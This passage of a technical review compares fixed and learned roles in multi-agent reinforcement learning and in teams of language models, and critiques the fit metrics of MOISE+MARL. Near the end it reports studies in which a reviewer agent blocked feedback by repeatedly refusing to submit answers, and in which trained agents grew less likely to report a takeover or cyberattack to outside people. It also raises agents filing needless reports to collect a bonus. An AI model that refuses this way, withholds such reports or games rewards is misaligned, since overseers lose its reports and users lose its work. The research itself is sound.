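4. **Obligations and permissions.** If agents in a role reach the goals of one mission and no others during some period, TEMM infers an obligation. If they may reach other goals too, it infers a permission.

Organisational fit is the sum of structural fit and functional fit. A separate consistency score measures how closely the inferred organisation resembles the one the designer imposed.

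Inferring obligations from an agent's history is the weakest step, because a server that only ever delivers dishes would have the same history whether it was obliged to do so or never had a reason to do anything else. The paper's definition of inheritance, where one role is a special case of another, also seems to contain a mistake. It requires the general role's sequence to contain the special role's. A pastry chef does everything that chefs have in common and more, so the special role's sequence should contain the general one's.

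### Three short histories

The paper describes TEMM informally and does not define the gap between a history and a role. For illustration, take three histories of four actions each:

| History | Actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | pick up, move, move, serve |
| 2 | pick up, move, serve, wait |
| 3 | chop, move, chop, wait |

The distance between two histories is the proportion of actions outside their longest common sequence, whose actions must occur in the same order in both histories but need not be consecutive. Histories 1 and 2 share "pick up, move, serve", so their distance is 0.25. Histories 2 and 3 share only "move, wait" (distance 0.5), and histories 1 and 3 share only "move" (distance 0.75).

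Clustering merges histories 1 and 2 first. The average distance from this pair to history 3 is 0.625, so merging all three requires a much looser standard of similarity. The analyst has to decide where to stop. Suppose the fit is the average share of each history that its role's common sequence covers:

| Largest distance allowed for a merge | Roles found | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 2, a server and a chopper | 0.83 |
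| 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 |

The agents behaved identically in every row. The middle setting gives the most sensible result, but the strictest setting gives the highest score because it treats every history as a separate role.

K-means has a similar problem. Suppose three successful teams leave their last dish on counters 1, 1 and 7. With two centres, K-means places them at counters 1 and 7, and every distance is zero. With one centre, it places it at counter 3, where no team left a dish, and the average distance is 2.7. K-means always returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the teams had that many goals.

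### Fit and consistency scores

Higher is better for both scores. The roles-only figures come from the comparison with AGR+MARL, which did not cover cyberdefence.

| Environment | Fit, no organisation | Fit, roles only | Fit, roles and goals | Consistency, roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Overcooked-AI | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Warehouse Management | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
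| Cyber-Defence | 0.45 | – | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In Predator-Prey, the score roughly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.87. The paper describes this as a 44% increase, but it is a rise of 44 percentage points, or about 102%. The paper also reports the kitchen's fit of 0.91 as 33% higher than the 0.58 for roles only, but the difference is 33 percentage points, or 57%.

Soulé and colleagues conclude that the framework effectively aligns agents with their organisation. They report that agents visibly behaved according to their roles in environments the researchers could watch, such as Predator-Prey. The unorganised teams provide a little more support, since the two that broke the rules least, in the kitchen and the warehouse, also had the highest fit. But this compares only four teams doing different jobs.

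Teams can also follow their rules and still have a low fit. If the roles-only teams had full masks, as the organised teams did, they broke no rules, yet their fit was only 0.56 to 0.61. In cyberdefence, the fully organised team never left its roles, but the fit between the inferred and imposed organisations was only 0.76. Soulé and colleagues attribute this to noise in the environment.

### What else could raise the score

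Organisational fit measures how closely agents follow the organisation that TEMM infers from their own behaviour. A team could therefore have a high fit while following an organisation the designer did not intend. If the chef and the server swapped jobs and kept perfectly to their new ones, their fit would be unchanged, and only the consistency score could reveal the swap.

However, Soulé and colleagues report no baseline consistency score from unorganised teams, since those teams had no imposed roles. They could still have compared the roles inferred for each unorganised team with the roles they wrote for that environment. Unorganised teams already followed the rules about nine times in ten, so their consistency might have been fairly high. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 0.89 consistency score in the kitchen environment comes from the organisation.

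Masks make behaviour more regular, which is likely to raise a score based on common sequences even if the agents learn nothing. Two untrained agents in the same situation that choose at random with equal probability among six actions make the same choice 17% of the time, and this rises to 50% if a mask leaves them two actions. A team whose agents always wait would have identical histories and no structural gap.

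The roles-only teams suggest that masks are not the main cause of the high scores. Roles alone account for between 23% and 30% of the total rise in fit, and the rest came when goals were added. The concern remains, because goals can have the same effect. The bonuses reward agents for producing certain sequences, and TEMM then searches the agents' histories for common patterns. A high score shows that the bonuses worked as training signals, but it does not show that the agents cook, since agents that dump ingredients beside the stove in every episode would be just as regular.

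Soulé and colleagues adjust the clustering settings by hand to avoid inferring false roles, and recommend that users study the results and remove remaining errors. This is reasonable for exploring an unfamiliar team, or in AOMEA, where the inferred specifications serve only as suggestions. But an analyst testing whether known roles are present may keep adjusting the settings until those roles appear.

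The scale is also unclear. The gaps that TEMM measures grow as behaviour becomes less organised, while the reported fit falls, so the gaps must be converted into fit scores in a way the paper does not describe. The paper also calls both components "structural", although the one based on goals is evidently meant to be functional. If each component ran from 0 to 1, their sum could reach 2. The highest reported value, 0.91, might therefore be nearly perfect or less than half of the maximum. Comparing scores within one environment is safer than treating 0.9 as a pass mark.

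### Checks that do not rely on TEMM

Goals are the easiest part to check, because the software already detects whether a history contains a goal's pattern. Soulé and colleagues could therefore report the share of episodes in which agents reached each goal, and do the same for unorganised teams without giving them the bonus. None of the published measures gives this share directly.

For roles, the analyst could tune the clustering settings on one set of episodes and apply them unchanged to another. Someone who did not know the designed roles should do the tuning. Random roles would be a useful control too. If teams with random roles also scored about 0.9 for fit, the score would be measuring regularity.

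In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) test whether an inferred pattern can reproduce the behaviour it describes. They recorded 1,000 episodes from each of four trained teams. Their program groups similar episodes, divides them into time intervals and keeps the actions that at least two agents take in the same interval. It then merges repetitions to produce a short script. For four tanks in a StarCraft battle, the script was to spread out at a distance, advance, and then jointly attack one enemy at a time.

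The researchers had agents follow this script in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. The agents won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% for the trained team. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers then altered the script:

| Version of the script | Battles won |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.2% |
| One spreading move altered | 88.1% |
| A later move also altered | 69.9% |
| No spreading moves | 19.8% |

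The replay result is stronger evidence than a clustering score, because a script that missed something essential would have lost battles. But the battle involves little randomness, which makes a fixed script unusually effective. The paper reports no replay results for its two more random tasks. In a survey, 31 people gave the explanations median ratings of 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction, but nobody tested whether the explanations helped them predict what the agents would do.

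MEASE also searches for joint strategies rather than roles. Its requirement that two agents take the same action would exclude most of the organisation in a kitchen, where only one agent cooks and only one serves. The replay test could still be applied to TEMM. A researcher could turn the inferred roles and goals into simple programmed agents, count the dishes they serve, and then scramble one role at a time. If scrambling the server's role made no difference, TEMM would probably have found a habit that did not affect the team's performance.

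A designer can check the rules against part of the intention behind them by writing that part down as a separate requirement. Adalat and colleagues do this for safety by checking each contract against a requirement for the whole team. In the kitchen, the requirement might be that no customer ever receives an empty plate. This check would expose the faulty pattern that lets a server deliver an empty plate on its second trip, even though the server's violation rate is zero.

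The method of Adalat and colleagues also covers every run the agents could produce, which testing cannot do. If 300 test episodes contain no empty plates, empty plates could still occur in up to 1% of episodes, at the 95% confidence level. Like other shields, however, the method needs an accurate model and cannot show that the server will eventually bring the food.

Formal checks cannot reveal a requirement that the designer forgot to write. To find one, people have to watch the agents, as Soulé and colleagues did, but preferably without knowing which teams were organised. Observers could watch unlabelled recordings and identify the chef, the assistant and the server. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in six, so a few dozen recordings would be enough to show whether the roles are recognisable. The observers could also note any behaviour that would be out of place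 in a sensibly run kitchen, whether or not a rule forbids it.

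## Fixed roles compared with roles that are learned or change

Suppose the kitchen delivers a dish every 10 steps until the server breaks down at step 40 of a 100-step episode. The chef keeps cooking and the assistant keeps chopping, as their roles require, while finished dishes pile up on the counter. If neither role includes delivering and the constraint hardness is 1, the team delivers 4 dishes instead of 10, but its violation rate is still 0%.

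### A role with nobody in it

Lowering the hardness is of only limited help. At a hardness of 0.9, the mask is off on one step in ten. To deliver a dish, the assistant has to pick it up and put it down in front of a customer. If its role forbids both actions, each takes an average of 10 steps instead of one, which adds about 18 steps to every delivery. The assistant also has to know how to deliver, which it had little reason to learn while the server was working. The lower hardness also lets all three agents leave their roles during normal operation.

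A designer can instead plan for the breakdown. A role's rules may depend on the agent's history, so the assistant's rules could allow it to deliver once finished dishes have stood on the counter for 15 steps. Training would have to include episodes in which the server fails, or the assistant would be allowed to deliver without having learned how. This works for the failures the designer anticipates, but the number of combinations in which some but not all agents fail rises from 6 with three agents to 1,022 with ten.

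Another obstacle is that the formal definition of MOISE+MARL pairs each agent with one role and each role with one agent, so the assistant could not also become a server. Taken literally, this would also stop several predators from sharing a role, so Soulé and colleagues probably meant something looser.

*Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026), a report on a contest for agents in changing environments, distinguishes losing an agent from changes in the tasks and in what agents can do. Like roles, goals can go out of date. If customers begin to order a dish that needs no chopping, the assistant will still chop, because training rewarded it for chopping.

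Soulé and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on specifications written in advance and may therefore struggle in highly dynamic or unstructured environments, where roles and missions are unclear or change over time. The higher robustness scores of their organised teams do not resolve this concern, because the rules in those tests covered every observation.

Removing the roles would not be enough to make a team adaptable, since learned coordination can be brittle too. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) tests coordinators trained to fight simulated wildfires in two places, Palisades and the Pyrenees. Each score is an average over 1,000 fires:

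| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 |
| Simple heuristics | 0.853 | −0.088 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 |

In the Pyrenees, the coordinator trained on Palisades scored below the simple heuristics and was statistically no better than random tactics. Training on both places solved the problem without measurably lowering performance in either. A designer who can simulate the likely changes should probably train on them before trying a more elaborate method. However, such training can't give an agent an action that its role forbids.

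### How RODE learns roles

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, kept the idea that a role limits an agent's actions but let the software work out the limits. Their method also lets agents change roles during an episode. It works in four steps:

1. **Learn what actions do.** The agents start with all actions available. From their first 50,000 steps, a neural network learns to represent each action as a short list of numbers, or vector. It does this by predicting the agent's next observation and the team's reward from the action's vector, the agent's current observation and the other agents' actions. Actions with similar effects end up with similar vectors.
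2. **Form the roles.** K-means sorts the vectors into groups, and each group becomes the action set of one role. Actions that fit nowhere go into every set. The sets then stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts 2 million steps.
3. **Choose a role.** At regular intervals, a role selector gives each agent a role on the basis of that agent's own history.
4. **Choose an action.** Until the next choice of role, the agent picks only from its role's action set.

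To choose a role, the selector turns the agent's history into a vector and multiplies it by the average vector of each role's actions. The result estimates the reward to expect from taking that role. With invented numbers for the kitchen and a history vector of (1, 3), the calculation looks like this:

| Role | Vectors of its actions | Average | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop (0.9, 0.1); cook (0.7, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
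| 2 | Pick up (0.3, 0.7); hand over (0.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.6 |

The agent takes role 2 and starts delivering. All agents share the selector and the role policies, so any of them could replace the missing server. But each agent chooses its role on its own, so several might start delivering at the same time. Training reduces this risk by evaluating the agents' role choices together, using the same kind of network that Q-Mix uses to combine action values.

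The test was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 small battles in which each agent controls one soldier. In one battle, 6 soldiers face 24 identical enemies. Each soldier has 30 possible actions, 24 of which are attacks, one for each enemy. The software sorted the actions into three recognisable groups: attacking, moving towards the enemy and moving away.

RODE had the highest win rate on 10 of the 14 maps, including all 9 in the benchmark's hard and super hard categories. On the 5 easy maps, it typically needed more training than the other methods. Wang, Gupta and colleagues suggest that easy battles require little exploration, so a smaller choice of actions helps less.

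On the three most difficult maps, the method's advantage largely disappeared when every role allowed all actions. When each role instead had a random set of actions, the team did no better than QMIX, which uses no roles. This second test is close to the control missing from the MOISE+MARL experiments, and it suggests that limiting each role's actions helps only if the roles group the right actions.

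The learned roles also transferred to larger battles. Each additional enemy adds a new attack action, so the software collected some samples from the new battle, found the old actions with similar effects, and put the new actions in the same roles. Without further policy training, agents that had learned in a team of 6 won 50% of battles with three times as many agents. If a role were a fixed list of actions, someone would have to extend the list. However, the new actions closely resembled the old ones, and a new kind of action would be a harder test.

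### Roles as patterns of behaviour

RODE's action sets stay fixed once it has formed them, and several other methods don't use such sets. The earlier *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents a role as a vector, which it derives from an agent's observations and feeds into the agent's policy. Agents with similar vectors behave similarly and share more of what they learn.

ACORM, the method in *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also turns an agent's history into a role vector, here made up of 64 numbers. Training pulls together the vectors of agents that behave alike and pushes apart those of agents that behave differently. When ACORM estimates the team's reward, an attention mechanism gives more weight to the roles that matter most in the current situation.

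When roles are derived from agents' histories, agents with similar histories may take the same role even when the task needs them to take different ones. In the kitchen without its server, if the chef and the assistant have both been standing by the same pile of finished dishes, both may become servers and leave nobody to cook. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two drones and two fires, where drones with similar observations take the same role and fly to the same fire.

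R3DM starts from ACORM's roles and adds a reward for roles that lead to different futures. One part of the reward is larger when an agent's choice of actions depends on its role. The other part comes from two learned models that predict what the agent will observe next, only one of which takes the agent's role as an input. The more the role improves the prediction, the larger this part is.

R3DM raised win rates by up to 20% in difficult StarCraft battles. On several easier maps in a newer, more random version of the benchmark, it won about as often as ACORM. In one battle, ACORM's agents all attacked together and were losing. When R3DM controlled the team, one soldier lured three enemies away while the others split into two groups and defeated the remaining enemies.

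Goel and colleagues also varied the number of roles from 2 to 8 in that battle. Training was fastest with 3 roles, but the final win rates were statistically indistinguishable. As with the supervised load-sharing teams, the form of the organisation affected training speed more than final performance. The designer still has to choose the number of roles in advance, although a poor choice seems to slow training rather than lower the final win rate.

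### Unfamiliar teammates

Replacing a server poses a different problem from losing one, because the new server may behave differently from the old one. *CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases. A controller uses all the agents' observations to assign each agent a role. One additional reward encourages the controller to consider other agents' behaviour when it chooses an agent's role, and another encourages roles that differ.

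The second reward is a determinant. For two roles it equals 1 − e⁻²ᵈ, where d is the distance between the roles, a measure of how different they are. The reward is 0 for identical roles, 0.63 at a distance of 0.5, and 0.86 at a distance of 1. It never exceeds 1, so making the two roles more different soon adds little to the reward.

Matsuyama and colleagues trained agents in teams of 2 to 4 to collect resources and defend a home against invaders. They then tested them in teams of 5, with either the whole team or only 1 to 4 of its members using the trained policy. Unfamiliar programs controlled the other members. These are the average rewards:

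| How agents get their roles | Training tasks | Team of 5, all trained | Team of 5, some unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9 | 118.4 | 110.0 |
| Learned from task reward alone | 115.5 | 176.1 | 93.0 |
| CORD | 138.5 | 183.4 | 139.2 |

Roles learned from the task reward alone worked well in a larger team, but with unfamiliar teammates their reward fell by 47%, to below that of random roles. The agents had apparently learned to rely on partners who behaved like those in training. CORD's reward fell by 24%. Weaker teammates may account for some of each loss, but they cannot explain why learned roles did worse than random ones.

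ROMA, whose roles are also learned, earned only 52.5 with unfamiliar teammates in the team of 5. CORD had the best win rate in 8 of 12 StarCraft tests with new team sizes or new teammates. Learned roles can therefore adapt better than the alternatives, but only when some methods are used to learn them. CORD's controller also needs information from the whole team periodically while the agents work, which might not be available in a kitchen with unreliable communication.

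### Events that change behaviour

Most of these methods choose roles again at set intervals. If the interval is long, a newly needed role stays unfilled until the next update. If it is very short, agents may switch back and forth without finishing anything. In *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026), agents instead change behaviour when something important happens, such as a door opening or an agent dropping out.

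All the agents share one policy network. When an event occurs, a second network takes the event and all the agents' observations as input, and produces a small adjustment to the shared policy for each agent. Each agent keeps its adjustment until the next event. The adjustment also serves as a simple memory, because it reflects what has already happened even if the agent can no longer observe it.

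The method completed at least 95% of episodes in each of four standard tasks. Among the competing methods, HyperMARL fixes each agent's behaviour for the whole episode, while CASH recalculates it at every step. CASH completed about half the episodes on a task where agents spread out to reach separate targets. In a football game, where the right behaviour depends on who has the ball, all the competing methods completed almost no episodes.

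Büchi and colleagues also built a task in which one agent holds down a plate to keep a door open while its teammates go through. Once a teammate stands on a second plate beyond the door, the first agent has to leave its plate and follow. None of the rival methods solved this task, and neither did a version of their own method that assigned behaviour only at the start, which left the last agent stuck behind the door. A designer who knew about both plates could write this change into a fixed role, but an agent that must hold the plate for the whole episode can never finish the task.

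In the test most relevant to the missing server, the researchers removed an agent partway through an episode, which had not happened in training. They did this at a random moment in the football game, and in the door task they removed the first agent to reach the second plate. Performance stayed well above what the rival methods achieved with no agent removed, so the remaining agents evidently redistributed the work.

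Büchi and colleagues also set a target for how much behaviours should differ, and claim to have proved that it does not interfere with maximising reward. The proof shows that training discards any part of an update that would change the amount of difference. The reward updates therefore do not conflict with the target, but the best joint policy may not have the required amount of difference. The experiments are more reassuring than the proof about the effect on performance, because completion rates were steady across a wide range of targets.

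This method still requires the designer to plan ahead, but by defining the events that should make a team reconsider rather than the right response to each. This seems a good trade because the events are usually easier to specify, though a server that slows down gradually might never trigger one. The method also needs a central controller that receives every agent's observations.

### What the designer gives up

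Learned roles come without names. RODE's role 2 is a group of actions, and a role in ACORM is 64 numbers. People can often name a role after watching some episodes, as they did with attacking and retreating in RODE or with the soldier that lured enemies away in R3DM. But the name describes what agents did in those episodes and may not fit what they do next. A fixed role such as "chef" has a meaning before training starts, so a restaurant's owner or a hygiene inspector can use it to say what the agent should do.

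Learned roles may also differ from one training run to the next. A designer can check the rules of a fixed role once and use them in every later run, but retraining may move an action from one learned role to another, so the designer has to check everything again.

The greatest loss in moving from fixed to learned roles is the ability to forbid actions. RODE restricts an agent to the actions in its current role, as a mask at full hardness would, but only until the next choice of role. The roles together contain every action, so an agent that may not touch the stove as a server can do so after becoming a cook. ROMA and ACORM use role vectors to influence the policy and do not rule out any action. The experiments with RODE, R3DM and CORD measured wins and rewards but not violation rates, so they cannot be compared with MOISE+MARL on that measure.

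A designer could combine the two approaches by adding a fixed mask to learned roles. The mask would enforce only the most important rules, and the agents would divide the rest of the work themselves. An agent could take an action only if both its learned role and the mask allowed it. Both would have to allow waiting, so that the agent always had at least one action available.

The wording of the fixed rules would also affect what happens when an agent fails. Under the rule "Only the chef may touch the stove", the kitchen shuts down if the chef breaks down. "Only one agent may touch the stove at a time" lets another agent take over, but separate action masks cannot enforce it unless the agents agree on whose turn it is. For safety, a designer might still prefer the first rule and accept that the kitchen stays closed until someone repairs the chef.

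### Planned reorganisation

Roles can also change without giving up their names. The method in *Using the moise+ for a cooperative framework of multi-agent system's reorganisation* replaces one explicit organisation with another. Applied to the missing server, its four phases might look like this:

| Phase | Question | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | When should the team reorganise? | No dish has left the counter for 15 steps |
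| Design | What other organisations are possible? | The assistant also delivers, or the chef delivers between dishes |
| Selection | Which one should the team adopt? | The one that served more dishes after earlier breakdowns |
| Implementation | How does the running team change over? | The assistant puts down its knife and receives new rules |

This work combined reorganisation with reinforcement learning as early as 2004. In simulated robot soccer, a special group of agents could change the team's organisation, and learned by reinforcement which organisation to select. The players followed whichever one was in force. In MOISE+MARL, by contrast, the players learn and the organisation stays fixed.

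Combining the two would let both levels learn. Lau and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with an upper level that learned which constraints to switch on. Supervisors that change rules during training are another partial example. Soulé and colleagues say they are working on roles and missions that evolve during training, so that agents can respond to changes in real time. They are also exploring whether language models could write specifications from observed behaviour.

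Giving trained agents new roles is harder than giving programmed agents new instructions, because an assistant that trained under a full mask, for example, has never practised delivering. One remedy is to train agents under several organisations and include each agent's current role in its observations. Another is to attach policies to roles rather than to agents, as RODE does, so that a replacement server can use what the old server learned.

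Learning at both levels would also make non-stationarity worse. Every change of organisation changes the kitchen the agents are adapting to, and as the agents improve, a different organisation may become the best one. Frequent reorganisation could prevent the agents from ever finishing their training.

Searching for a new organisation also takes time. Köhler-Bußmeier, Sudeikat and Wellershaus (2026) point out that finding the best one for each situation while a system is running requires a great deal of computation. They propose "organizational modes", a lighter form of reorganisation that depends on the context. For a kitchen, a designer might prepare one organisation for normal service and one for each agent that could be missing, check them all before opening time, and then let the software switch between them.

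### Teams of language models

Many teams of language models also have roles, but the designer usually sets them in a prompt, a written instruction each model receives. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares such prompts with MOISE+. A prompt can contain the same duties and prohibitions as a formal role, but nothing makes them binding.

In the experiments, teams of three agents worked on mathematics and science problems. A planner divided up the problem, an executor solved it, and a reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. An outside evaluator, which had the correct answer, then accepted the submission or rejected it with a hint. In the comparison team, all three agents received the same prompt, which assigned no roles.

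Without role instructions, the agents largely stopped dividing the work, and each tended to solve the whole problem and give its own answer. The accuracy of the first submitted answer did not fall, so the specialisation produced by the roles had brought no benefit at this stage.

When the first answer was wrong, the team without roles did better in all five combinations of model and problem set. The reviewer in the team with roles often refused to submit an answer, so that team received fewer hints. In a test on 400 problems with one model, Yang, Thakur and colleagues kept the roles but forced the team to submit an answer in every round. The team eventually solved 61.3% of the problems it had first got wrong, up from 19.8%, and there was no longer a detectable difference from the team without roles.

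The roles therefore did harm mainly by letting one agent block feedback. This harm depends on having an evaluator that has the correct answer and that agents can consult freely. If every submission used a lot of resources or could not be undone, a cautious reviewer might be worth having.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues also tried something close to an action mask. They prevented the planner from giving a final answer by making it write in a format that had no place for one. This enforced the division of labour, but 8% to 17% of attempts ran out of retries without finishing, and overall accuracy did not improve.

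Other prompted organisations have mixed results. In *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), company-style roles arranged in three layers beat a flat team with similar roles on two reading benchmarks, for all three models tested. On a third benchmark, which requires reasoning about long stories, the layered team lost with two of the three models. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it scored 59.5% and the flat team scored 69.0%. The layered team used 46% to 79% less text across the tests, including those where it scored lower.

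Reinforcement learning can also train such teams. In *Avalon-M1*, the chief executive agent and up to eight specialists share one underlying model, trained on 147 kinds of task. Nobody prescribed the roles, and the chief executive can dismiss or replace specialists during a task.

The organisations changed as training progressed. On software-building tasks, the share of new hires with a leading role rose from about 1% to 11%. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. Opening plans increasingly divided the work into building, testing and reviewing, rather than giving each agent one component. These changes were partly prompted by a training penalty for hiring fewer agents than the budget allowed, but that penalty does not explain why a larger share of new hires became leaders.

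The trained teams scored 39.0% on a difficult benchmark of mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. The teams did not improve results on coding, despite their new division of labour. Averaged over several benchmarks, a single agent allowed to write as much text as a whole team recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage but took roughly three times as long, so most of the benefit of the organisation was speed.

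Two other models, which had not been trained in this kind of organisation, scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they worked as teams in the same software than when they worked alone. This suggests that models have to learn to use such an organisation.

Throughout the same training, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions in simulated tests of human oversight. But in two of three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to people outside the organisation. The researchers suspect this is because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not test the explanation. A designer using MOISE+ could make reporting an obligation from the start. MOISE+MARL would turn that obligation into a bonus, and the designer would then have to make sure that agents did not file needless reports to collect it.
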